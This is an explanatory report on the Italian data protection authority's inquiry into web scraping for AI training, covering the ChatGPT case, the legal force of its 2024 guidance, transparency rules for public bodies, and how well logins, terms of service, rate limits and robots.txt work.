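# The Italian data protection authority's inquiry and guidance on web scraping for AI training

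## From the ChatGPT case to the inquiry into web scraping

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante) is Italy's data protection authority. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data in force since 2018. In November 2023 the Garante announced an inquiry into how websites protect the personal data they publish against mass collection by AI developers. In May 2024 it issued a seven-page information note suggesting four kinds of voluntary countermeasure to website operators.

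In March 2023, before the inquiry, the Garante ordered OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It later fined the company €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in 2026. Like the ChatGPT case, the inquiry concerned personal data that companies take from the web to train AI, but it focused on the websites that publish the data rather than a company that collects it.

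### How a web page becomes training data

Suppose an Italian town council publishes the ranking list of a hiring competition, with the candidates' names, because the law on administrative transparency requires it. Eventually a crawler will visit the page. A crawler, or bot, is a program that requests web pages automatically, and it can reach anything a site leaves open to the public. The best-known crawlers are run by search engines, such as Googlebot, which reads pages so that Google can index them.

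The Garante's information note, *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa* (2024), defines web scraping as mass, indiscriminate collection by crawling, combined with storing the data for later analysis and use. A developer of generative AI can run its own crawlers and store the results, download a collection scraped by someone else, or do both. The Garante's examples of outside suppliers are Common Crawl, an American non-profit with an open archive of web pages; LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets; and Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform that hosts them. Some training data are not scraped, as when a social network trains a model on its own users' posts.

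Outside collections make it harder for a website's operator to find out who has used its data. The council in the example may find only Common Crawl's bot in its server logs and never learn which companies trained models on its list.

*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Garante's ChatGPT investigation, summarises a letter OpenAI sent the authority on 20 November 2023. In the letter, OpenAI said that more than 99 per cent of its data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, came from public sources such as Common Crawl. The rest came from licensed datasets or from OpenAI itself. OpenAI said that it filtered out hate speech, adult content, spam and content-aggregation sites, but that it could not exclude personal information from the outset because the model needs such information to learn how language works and to answer users' questions.

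The Garante also cites an estimate by the security company Imperva that bots generated 49.6 per cent of all internet traffic in 2023. The Garante puts the share ten years earlier at 43 per cent. Both figures include bots run by search engines and fraudsters, so at best they roughly indicate how much scraping AI developers do.

### The GDPR terms

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, including a name on a public web page. The person or body that decides why and how to process the data is the *controller* and is responsible for the processing. The council is the controller of the list it publishes. The inquiry dealt with public and private bodies that, like the council, run a website or platform and are controllers of the personal data on it. These bodies are the *site operators* in this report.

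All processing needs a *legal basis*, which means at least one of the six grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Legitimate interests qualify only if the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh them. The council can rely on a legal obligation. A company that copies the list to train a model becomes a controller in its own right and cannot rely on the council's obligation, so it needs its own ground. OpenAI chose legitimate interests.

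Two principles in Article 5 also matter here. *Purpose limitation* forbids using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. *Accountability* requires a controller to judge for itself what compliance involves and to be able to prove that it complied. Much of the ChatGPT case was about this duty to prove compliance.

### The ChatGPT case

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative, and its concerns went beyond the bug. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for OpenAI using the data to train its models. The Garante also objected to false statements about people in the chatbot's answers and to the lack of any check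 on users' ages. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions. Several of them protected people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data might have gone into its training. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining what it did with these people's data, and give them a way to object and to have errors corrected or, failing that, the data erased. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interests instead. Finally, it had to run a campaign in the Italian media telling the public that it had probably collected their data. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions and had chosen legitimate interests as its basis for training.

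The investigation continued for another year and a half. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet. On training, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis before it began processing, or even by 30 November 2022, when it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI had produced an impact assessment first drafted in February 2023 and an undated assessment of its legitimate interests. It argued that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch.

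The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training. It sent that question to the Irish data protection authority (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*).

Ireland became involved through the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company processes data across several EU countries and has its main or only EU establishment in one of them, that country's authority takes the lead, and the company deals with that authority alone. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act in its own territory. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had opened sanction proceedings, but it did not reach a decision for nearly nine more months.

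Because of that gap, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March for lack of competence. The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements completed before 15 February 2024, and that only continuing ones belonged to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common guidance. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment before a final decision. The court also objected on practical grounds that, if competence depended on whether an infringement was complete or continuing, a judge would have to examine the merits to determine who was competent to decide them. It held that the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully in January 2024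 but should have handed them over the following month.

OpenAI had put forward ten grounds of appeal. The court accepted the first and declared the other nine "absorbed", which in Italian procedure means that it did not need to rule on them. Those nine included the fifth ground, on the legal basis for training, so the judgment is no authority on whether a company may train a model on scraped personal data. Nobody in the Italian proceedings answered that question, since the Garante had passed the core of it to the Irish data protection authority.

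Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged infringements now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will take them up. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the court's reasoning on competence unpersuasive. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), they doubt that Ireland has any power over conduct from before OpenAI was established there, in which case no authority could act on it. The judgment leaves the point open, because the court ruled on the limits of the Garante's powers and did not examine how far back Ireland's powers reach.

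There is no public sign that the Garante has appealed. In June 2026 PPC Land still described an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, as a possibility. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment. On its website, the Garante has replaced the text of the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) with a notice saying that it has "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment. The word "temporarily" may mean that the Garante has not given up on the decision, but this is weak evidence, and an appeal could be pending but unreported.

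### The inquiry, step by step

The Garante announced the inquiry on 22 November 2023, while the ChatGPT investigation was still under way. Elvira Pollina of Reuters noted that the statement named no company. The Garante wanted to find out whether websites had adequate measures against the mass collection of personal data for training algorithms. It reserved the right to take any necessary steps afterwards, including urgent ones. Masnada and Nunziante (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority launches public consultation on webscraping*, thought that these steps might include orders and warnings.

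The formal decision to open the inquiry followed on 21 December 2023, and a notice appeared in Italy's Official Gazette on 18 January 2024. In the notice, *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»* (2024), the Garante asked for observations, comments and practical proposals on the measures that site operators had taken or could take. Anyone with an interest could respond by email, and the Garante particularly invited trade associations, consumer associations, experts and academics. It added that the contributions would not bind its later decisions.

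Sources give different dates for the end of the consultation. Digital Policy Alert gives 21 January 2024, sixty days after the November announcement. That can hardly be right, since it would have left people three days to respond to the notice in the Gazette. The Garante's original wording, reproduced in Privacy Academy's *Cittadini digitali e webscraping*, a set of slides by an Italian lawyer, counted the sixty days from the publication of a consultation notice. The Gazette notice then set the starting point as its own publication on 18 January 2024, which puts the deadline at 18 March 2024.

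Little is known about who responded. In *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024), the decision adopting the information note, the Garante says that it took account of the contributions it had received. It does not name the contributors, give their number or summarise their arguments in either the decision or the note, and none of the submissions appears to be public. It is therefore unclear whether the four countermeasures came from site operators, outside experts or the Garante's own staff.

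### Did the ChatGPT case prompt the inquiry?

The Garante gave a reason for the inquiry other than the ChatGPT case. In the announcement, as reproduced in the Privacy Academy slides, it pointed to the known practice of "various" AI platforms of scraping enormous quantities of personal data that public and private bodies have put online for specific purposes, such as news reporting and administrative transparency. The Garante repeated the substance of this in its decision of May 2024, which does not mention ChatGPT. In *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, the Italian practitioners Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025) also attribute the inquiry to widespread scraping by AI platforms.

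The link between the ChatGPT case and the inquiry comes from the press. Pollina's report mentions the ChatGPT ban from earlier that year as background, without claiming that it led to the inquiry.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that the ChatGPT case and the inquiry were connected. The lack of a legal basis for training was among the Garante's complaints against OpenAI from the start, so by November 2023 it had spent eight months on the subject. In the letter of 20 November, two days before the Garante announced the inquiry, OpenAI told it that website owners could keep out its crawler, GPTBot, with robots.txt, a file in which a site tells crawlers which pages they may visit. When the Garante adopted the note, it listed among its considerations that some developers had themselves offered websites ways to opt out. The ChatGPT investigation very probably shaped what the Garante knew about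 scraping. It is a reasonable guess that the investigation also caused the inquiry, but no document directly supports this.

### An inquiry into the websites

Unusually, the inquiry did not target the scrapers, as the Garante's earlier scraping cases had when it ruled that Clearview, an American company, and Trovanumeri, an online platform, had collected data unlawfully. It covered all controllers who operate in Italy and make their users' personal data available online, according to *Italian Privacy Authority Launches Investigation Into Online Data Collection For AI Training* (2023), by the law firm Trevisan & Cuonzo. These included town councils, newspapers and social networks. A company that scraped their pages was covered only in so far as it ran a website of its own.

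The Garante observed in the note that discussion of scraping usually focuses on those who process the scraped data, and said it would look instead at those who make the data available. AI developers still had the same obligations, including the need for a legal basis.

This had a practical advantage, although the Garante did not mention it. An AI company can acquire an establishment in Ireland and take its case there, as OpenAI was about to do, but the Garante remains the supervisory authority for an Italian town council whatever happens to the companies that scrape it. The disadvantage is that anything the Garante asked of the council would burden a body that did not do the scraping and had only published data, often because the law required it to.

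## What the guidance asks of site operators, and its legal force

The Garante asked little of site operators, and it cannot fine anyone merely for ignoring its guidance. It adopted the information note on 20 May 2024, in decision no. 329, and announced it in a press release on 30 May. The decision and the note appeared in the *Gazzetta Ufficiale* (2024), the Official Gazette, no. 132 of 7 June.

### Legal status

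Article 58 GDPR lets data protection authorities order a controller to change its practices, ban processing and impose fines. The Garante used powers of this kind against OpenAI. It based the note only on Article 57(1)(b), which gives authorities the task of promoting public awareness and understanding of data protection risks, rules, safeguards and rights. It did not cite the part of Article 57 that covers making controllers aware of their obligations. The omission may mean nothing, but it fits the rest of the decision, in which the Garante tells operators not to read the measures as GDPR obligations.

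The measures are therefore optional, but operators are less free to ignore them. The Garante writes in the decision that operators "will have to" assess whether to adopt them, and in the note's conclusion that they "should" assess, case by case, when they need to keep personal data away from other people's bots. The accountability principle also supports making an assessment, since a controller must be able to show how it reached its decisions. An operator that considered the measures, adopted none and recorded why is probably safer than one that never considered them.

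The Garante addresses operators "established" in Italy in its decision, but those that "operate" there in its note. This difference would matter to a foreign platform with many Italian users if the guidance were binding.

### The judgment an operator has to make

The Garante lists what an operator should consider without setting out a procedure, but the considerations have a natural order.

Under the guidance, an operator first considers why it published the data and on what legal basis. The Garante's examples are transparency duties, legal notices, public tenders, the right to report news, and a contract with the people concerned.

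The next question is whether AI training is compatible with that purpose and basis. The Garante leans towards no, observing in the decision that controllers publish personal data for specific purposes "normally different" from building open databases on which others can train AI. A different purpose can still be compatible, however, and the Garante offers no method for deciding when it is. Article 6(4) GDPR lists factors to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. But that list is meant for a controller planning a new use of data, whereas a site operator has to judge someone else's use, often without knowing who they are or what the model will do.

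If training looks incompatible, the operator checks whether a law obliges it to publish the data or let others reuse them. Such a law can rule out some or all of the measures. Other laws, such as copyright, may give the operator further reasons to object to scraping.

Finally, it considers the technology's capabilities and cost, with particular allowance for small and medium-sized firms. The Garante admits that none of its measures can stop scraping completely.

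A hypothetical firm with six employees runs an online directory of piano teachers in Turin. Each entry has a name, a photograph, a phone number and a short biography. Parents can leave reviews, and some mention their children by name.

The firm publishes the entries under its contracts with the teachers, so that parents can find the teachers. For the reviews, it relies on its legitimate interest in running a useful directory. It might well reach different answers for the two kinds of data on whether AI training is compatible with the reasons for publishing them. The teachers want strangers to find them, and some would be pleased if a chatbot recommended them. A seven-year-old whose mother praised a teacher's patience has no such interest, and neither mother nor child would expect the review to end up in a training set. The firm decides that training is incompatible with publishing the reviews,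 but it has no strong objection to training on the teachers' names and biographies.

No law requires the firm to publish any of this, so it is free to restrict access. It could put the whole directory behind a login, but parents would go elsewhere and the teachers would stop paying. It could put only the reviews behind a login, which would take a few days' programming. It could also use robots.txt to ask the best-known AI crawlers to stay away, which takes a few minutes. The firm does this, adds a ban on scraping to its terms of service, asks parents not to name children in future and keeps a one-page record of its reasons. Another firm could reasonably stop at the robots.txt file, or conclude that the reviews justified a login. The Garante's test allows all of these outcomes, so it places little burden on firms and is hard to fail.

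### What the note leaves out

The Garante declined to decide whether scraping for AI training is lawful, writing that the answer depends on the competing rights in each case and cannot be given in purely theoretical terms. This is awkward for operators such as the piano directory, which has to decide whether training is compatible with its purposes while the authority leaves open whether the training is legal at all. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, cover the duties of those who scrape.

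The note also excludes what the Garante calls "malicious" scraping, in which someone exploits weaknesses in a poorly secured system. In those cases, Article 32 GDPR already imposes a binding duty on controllers to keep personal data secure to a level appropriate to the risk.

To illustrate this, the Garante cites a November 2022 decision against Meta, Facebook's owner, by the Irish Data Protection Commission (2022). The commission had opened its inquiry in April 2021, after media reports that a dataset of Facebook users' personal data was available online. The inquiry covered Facebook Search and the contact importers of Messenger and Instagram. A contact importer matches the phone numbers in a user's address book to profiles, so someone who uploads enough numbers can find out whose they are. By the Garante's account, third parties scraped the data of about 533 million users between May 2018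 and September 2019. The commission fined Meta €265 million.

The case is an odd choice for a point about Article 32. According to the EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook "Data Scraping" inquiry*, the Irish authority found breaches of Article 25, on data protection by design and by default. Among other things, that article requires that a service's default settings not open personal data to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned has chosen this. A controller can breach that rule without anyone breaking into its systems. The Garante itself says Meta had set up the tools in a way that did not comply with the GDPR. The case is closer to that of a law-abiding crawler reading a badly designed public page than the word "malicious" suggests.

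### Where optional measures meet binding duties

The Garante's decision also makes the boundary less clear. In a recital, the Garante states that operators must respect purpose limitation, data minimisation, and integrity and confidentiality. These principles are binding, and the last includes protecting data against unauthorised or unlawful processing. In the note, the Garante describes the measures as a way to prevent third parties from using data in ways the operator considers unauthorised. It is therefore uncertain whether the piano directory would breach the GDPR if it had decided that training on its reviews was incompatible with their purpose, knew that a few lines in robots.txt would turn away some of the crawlers, and did nothing.

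The argument for answering no is that purpose limitation governs what a controller does with the data it holds. On this view, the AI company is responsible for the training because it trained the model and the directory did not.

On the other hand, the directory itself exposed the reviews, and the duty of confidentiality includes guarding against what other people do. The Garante also tells operators to choose measures in light of the state of the art, the cost, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Article 32 uses almost the same words to define how much security is compulsory. If an operator applies those criteria and finds that a measure is cheap, well known and useful against a serious risk, it is hard to see why the operator should still be free to refuse it.

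Eighteen months after the note, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered part of this question in a case that did not involve AI. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), in August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, which owned the marketplace, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online. She sued Russmedia, and a Romanian appeal court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required of the company.

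The CJEU ruled on 2 December 2025 that the operator of such a marketplace is a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. Among other duties, the operator must take security measures under Article 32 of the GDPR to prevent other sites from copying and unlawfully publishing advertisements that contain sensitive data (the GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion and sex life). It must consider every available technical measure that can block copying. The court added that Article 32 does not require perfect security, and that copying alone does not prove an operator's measures were inadequate.

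The advertisement was on a public page, so people could copy it without exploiting a weakness in Russmedia's systems. The court still applied Article 32. The Garante had treated security as a legal obligation and left operators to choose whether to act against ordinary scraping of public pages. That distinction therefore no longer holds for sensitive data on a marketplace.

It is uncertain how much further the ruling goes. It concerned republication on other websites, and adding a page to a training set does not republish it. But the court reasoned that people whose data spread beyond the original site lose control over them and can no longer have them erased in practice, and a training set presents much the same problem. An Italian operator that publishes sensitive data would be unwise to treat the Garante's measures as optional. The court imposed no comparable duty for ordinary data such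 as the piano teachers' phone numbers, and for such data the Garante's statement that the measures are voluntary is still a fair guide.

### Public bodies and the transparency decree

The law can forbid a public body to use the measures. Legislative decree 33/2013, Italy's main law on administrative transparency, requires public administrations to publish documents about their organisation and activities in a section of their websites called "Amministrazione trasparente" ("Transparent administration"). Many of these documents, like the council's list of candidates, contain personal data. The Garante stated in its decision that the decree still applies in full, together with the rules on reusing public-sector information, but it did not explain which measures a council could still use.

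In September 2024 one municipality's officer for transparency and the prevention of corruption wrote to the Autorità Nazionale Anticorruzione (ANAC), the national anti-corruption authority, which oversees compliance with the decree. The officer asked how to stop the scraping of personal data on the mandatory pages while keeping them transparent. ANAC's council considered the question on 30 January 2025.

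ANAC replied that Article 9 of the decree forbids administrations to use filters or other technical means to stop web search engines from indexing and searching the section. Article 7 requires them to publish in open formats and to allow reuse, with no restrictions except that reusers must cite the source and respect the integrity of the data. Article 7-bis lets search engines index personal data in the documents, apart from sensitive data and data about criminal matters. ANAC concluded that technical barriers to search engines in this section breach the decree, even when an administration puts them up to prevent scraping.

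In *Trasparenza* (2020), a notice published long before the note, ANAC reported that some administrations were keeping search engines out of these pages and reminded them of the law. A strict line on search engines makes sense, because a public body might well welcome an excuse to make its contracts and salaries harder to find.

ANAC did not discuss login areas, the first measure in the Garante's note, but Article 2(2) of the decree rules them out for the mandatory pages too. It gives everyone the right to access those pages directly and immediately, without authentication or identification (Normattiva, 2020).

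It is less clear whether a council may exclude only the crawlers that collect data for AI training. ANAC's conclusion mentions only search engines, and a council can refuse some AI crawlers without affecting search. The Garante explains in the note that a site can refuse Google-Extended, the name Google uses in robots.txt for AI training, without changing its place in Google's search results. A council that refused both Google-Extended and OpenAI's GPTBot would leave its pages as easy to find as before.

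The main argument against this is that a council that turns away AI developers is arguably restricting reuse in a way that Article 7 of the decree does not allow. *Newsletter 7/2025* (2025), from the Italian legal publisher Legislazione Tecnica, reads ANAC's reply this broadly and concludes that technical limits on access to the section cannot be the answer to scraping.

The decree's wording seems to favour the narrower reading. Article 9 names search engines, and Article 7 makes reuse subject to data protection law. A line in robots.txt also doesn't stop anyone from downloading the documents in another way. But ANAC has not endorsed this reading. When the officer asked which measures the municipality could take, ANAC named only what it could not do. A council that relies on the narrower reading therefore does so at its own risk.

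Many chatbots now search the web to answer questions, and ANAC did not consider whether their crawlers count as search engines. A council would also find it harder to defend blocking Common Crawl's bot than blocking GPTBot, because AI training is only one use of Common Crawl's archive. ANAC's answer covered only "Amministrazione trasparente", not other pages that councils must publish, such as the online notice boards for official acts.

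Blocking every unfamiliar bot would be a mistake in any case, because a council could shut out scraping software that checks whether it obeys the decree. One such tool, TrasparenzAI, monitors the transparency pages automatically. Its manual explains that administrations organise these pages so differently that checking them is slow and expensive for ANAC. According to *TrasparenzAI, software open source per verificare gli obblighi di pubblicazione delle PA*, a press release from Italy's National Research Council (CNR), the tool crawls and scrapes the pages of all 23,663 public administrations in less than 20 hours.

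The safe option for a council is to publish less. ANAC reminded the municipality that personal data in the documents must be relevant and not excessive, and Legislazione Tecnica likewise says the remedy is to choose carefully which data to publish. The Garante has real powers over excessive publication. On 10 July 2025, as the same newsletter reports, it objected to ANAC's draft templates for publishing appointments of senior health managers, which included shortlisted candidates' names, CVs and scores that the decree did not require. It warned that search engines could index the data and others could reuse them. In a decision of the same date, it fined a university €4,000 for several breaches, including putting internal papers about a teaching appointment online when the decree required only the final results.

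## The four recommended measures and how well they work

A private operator such as the piano directory can use all four measures the note recommends, while a council can use few of them on its transparency pages. The Garante does not estimate how much scraping each measure prevents. Researchers have since tested how well some of them work, especially robots.txt.

### Areas for registered users

An operator can put pages behind a login. The Garante calls this a valid precaution, because it takes the data out of public reach. A crawler that followed a link to the piano directory's reviews would reach only a login form.

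Putting reviews behind a login would also block Googlebot, so the reviews would drop out of search results. A login protects less if anyone can open an account with an email address, since a company that badly wants the reviews can open one too.

Registration also raises a privacy problem. Parents who now read the reviews anonymously would have to give the directory their email addresses, which it would have to keep secure. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a controller may collect only the data it needs for its purpose, and the Garante warns operators against unjustified registration requirements. It cites the Finnish data protection authority's decision that the online shop Verkkokauppa.com could not make customers create an account for a single purchase. The directory could probably justify asking for an email address and a password, but it would struggle to justify asking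 for a child's age.

### Terms of service

An operator can forbid scraping in its terms of service, but a crawler can still retrieve the page. The Garante describes the clause as a purely legal precaution that works after the fact, by letting the operator sue a scraper for breach of contract. The prospect of a lawsuit may also deter others. The Garante's example is YouTube, whose terms forbid automated access except by public search engines that follow its robots.txt file or by anyone with YouTube's written permission.

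A claim for breach needs a contract, and the Garante does not explain how a scraper becomes party to one. A person who ticks a box when opening an account has plainly accepted the terms, but a company can crawl public pages without anyone there ticking a box or possibly even reading the terms. The operator would have to argue that the company accepted them by using the site. That argument is stronger if the company keeps crawling after the operator has written to it. It is very weak against a developer that downloads the page from Common Crawl's archive, because that developer never visited the site. A ban on scraping therefore works best together with a login, which gives the operator a record of acceptance.

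The Garante also says such terms are effective in protecting copyright works. Dinzinger, Heß and Granitzer (2024), in *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI*, explain that EU copyright law lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining, so an objection can have legal effect without a contract. But data protection law gives website operators no such opt-out, so their objection is only one factor in weighing the scraper's legitimate interests against people's rights.

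Terms of service that ban scraping are common on sites whose content has ended up in training data. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion links to captioned images. Of the English-language samples from the 50 web domains that supplied the most, 60 per cent came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Some of those sites may have added the ban afterwards, since CommonPool draws on pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025). Even so, the figure gives little reason to think that terms of service keep content out of training data.

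### Traffic monitoring and rate limiting

Operators can monitor the requests their servers receive and look for unusual patterns, such as one visitor opening every page in alphabetical order. They can also use rate limiting, which normally means capping the number of pages a visitor may request in a given time. A crawler that exceeds the cap gets an error message instead of the page. The Garante describes rate limiting as admitting only requests from certain IP addresses, which is closer to an allowlist and would not suit a public website.

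The benefit of a rate limit depends on the size of the site. If the piano directory has 400 pages and allows each IP address two pages a minute, a single crawler could copy everything in three hours and twenty minutes. A much lower cap would annoy parents who are comparing teachers. With the same two-page cap, a single crawler would need nine and a half years to copy a social network with ten million profiles, but a scraper using a thousand addresses would need only three and a half days.

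At least one AI company does spread its requests across many networks. Between September and November 2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested AI search agents, which fetch web pages to answer a user's question. Requests from Elon Musk's xAI came from more than a thousand networks and gave the names of ordinary browsers in the user-agent, the line in which a program identifies itself to a website. Of 100 xAI requests checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would have missed most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic used their own names and one or two cloud networks. These agents are not training crawlers, so the experiment shows that an AI company can get round rate limits, but not that any company does so to collect training data.

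An operator can also ask crawlers to slow down by adding a "Crawl-delay" line to robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, asked for 30 seconds between requests on a university website. Crawlers that collect AI training data complied about 56 per cent of the time. Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied 48 per cent of the time, which was not a significant change from its earlier behaviour. Anthropic now says that it respects such delays "where appropriate".

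### CAPTCHAs, markup, images and blocked bots

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from computers. The Garante writes that CAPTCHAs stop bots by requiring an action only a human can perform. That was already doubtful in 2024. Kim and colleagues note that AI has made CAPTCHAs easy to solve, citing research that goes back to 2014, though they give no success rates. CAPTCHAs may still keep out companies that choose to respect them, and Anthropic says that its bots will not try to get past them. They also burden human visitors, who have to solve them, and especially blind people if the puzzle is visual.

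The Garante also suggests changing a site's HTML markup, the code that structures a page, from time to time or even at random. A scraper written for one site may rely on that markup. If it copies whatever is in the box labelled "phone", for example, it fails when the label changes. A crawler that gathers text for AI training can take all the text on the page, so this measure is more likely to hinder a competitor copying the directory's phone numbers than to hinder OpenAI. Changing the markup can also confuse screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people and depend on orderly markup. Loading text through JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, may work better. Chen and colleagues found that none of the search agents they tested could read text loaded only this way, but they did not test training crawlers.

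Websites can display short texts such as phone numbers as images. A bot then needs optical character recognition (OCR) to read them, which in the Garante's view makes extraction significantly more complex. But Lee and colleagues ran free OCR software on tens of millions of CommonPool's images despite limited storage and computing power, so the obstacle is smaller than the Garante suggests. Images also prevent visitors from copying the text, as the Garante admits, and screen readers from reading it. Websites usually help blind visitors by attaching a written description (alt text) to the image. But scrapers could then collect the phone number from the alt text, which is where CommonPool's captions come from.

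Finally, an operator can search its log files for the user-agents of unwanted bots and refuse their requests. Unlike robots.txt, this withholds the page. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 14 per cent of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's user-agents. The method works only on bots that give their real names, and the Garante acknowledges that user-agents can be anonymous, uninformative or fake. It is also a poor defence against AI training by Google, because Googlebot collects pages for both search and training, and a site that blocks it risks disappearing from Google's search results.

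### An example of robots.txt

Robots.txt is a plain text file at a fixed address on each website. This version excludes GPTBot and Google-Extended but admits search crawlers:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first group of lines closes every page to the two names in it. The second group opens the site to everyone else.

GPTBot requests the file, finds its own name and requests no other pages. Googlebot finds no group with its name, so it follows the rules for "*" and can read the whole site. Google-Extended is not a separate crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name controls some of the ways Google's generative models may use a site's content, without changing what Googlebot collects. Google therefore still has a copy of the reviews, and the operator relies on Google's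 promise about how it will use them.

Common Crawl's CCBot also obeys robots.txt, but this file does not name it, so it follows the rules for "*", copies the pages and adds them to Common Crawl's public archive. OpenAI has drawn on that archive and can get the pages there without sending GPTBot. The operator could prevent this by adding CCBot to the first group, but the site's pages would then be missing from an archive that people also use for other purposes.

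An undeclared crawler may never request robots.txt. If it does, the rules for "*" allow it in, and even a ban on all crawlers would not block its access. In the server logs, it may look like a person using Chrome. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found signs of such visits in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They built 20 websites that showed each visiting program different invented facts, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. Six chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown to visitors posing as ordinary browsers. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared user-agents on sites that had disallowed its declared crawler, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol.

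### The Garante's doubts about robots.txt

The Garante calls robots.txt a targeted measure of limited effectiveness. One of its three reasons is that the protocol is not a recognised standard, so compliance depends on an ethical commitment by scrapers. That premise was out of date, because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had published the protocol as RFC 9309 in September 2022, with the status of "Proposed Standard". The Garante's conclusion still holds, because the standard contains no means of enforcement. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". It warns that listing a page's path in the file makes that path public, and advises operators who need to control access to use a security measure such as a login.

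The Garante also objects that some bots, such as CCBot, collect data for several purposes, and that AI developers often use it. This is a gap in the protocol, which lets an operator choose which crawlers to admit but not what happens to the pages afterwards. An IETF working group is trying to fill it with a common vocabulary for preferences about AI use. In August 2026 the draft *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. Anthropic began recognising a "no AI training" signal based on this work on 30 October 2026.

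The remaining objection is that some AI developers have not explained what their bots are for, and the Garante names ClaudeBot as an example. Anthropic has since explained ClaudeBot's purpose. According to its current documentation, ClaudeBot collects content that may contribute to training, two other bots handle search and users' requests, and all three obey robots.txt. Anthropic also publishes the IP addresses its crawlers use, which helps operators spot impostors.

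Blocking a bot can stop robots.txt from working. If a server refuses every request from ClaudeBot, including the one for robots.txt, the bot cannot read the rule that excludes it. The robots.txt standard (Koster et al.) allows a crawler that is refused the file to behave as if there were no rules. Operators who use both measures should therefore let the bots they block read robots.txt.

### Which crawlers obey

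Two studies tested whether training crawlers obey robots.txt. From September 2024 to March 2025, Liu and colleagues ran two small websites, one that banned all crawlers and one that banned each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting, and seven obeyed. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

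Kim and colleagues studied traffic from 130 self-declared bots on 36 websites over 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site, they tried four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The stricter versions included a partial ban, which allowed most bots to access only one section of the site, and a total ban, which allowed them to access only the robots.txt file. The researchers calculated what share of each bot's requests complied.

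| Training crawler | Obeyed a total ban (Liu and colleagues) | Compliance with partial ban (Kim and colleagues) | Compliance with total ban (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Yes | No figure | No figure |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

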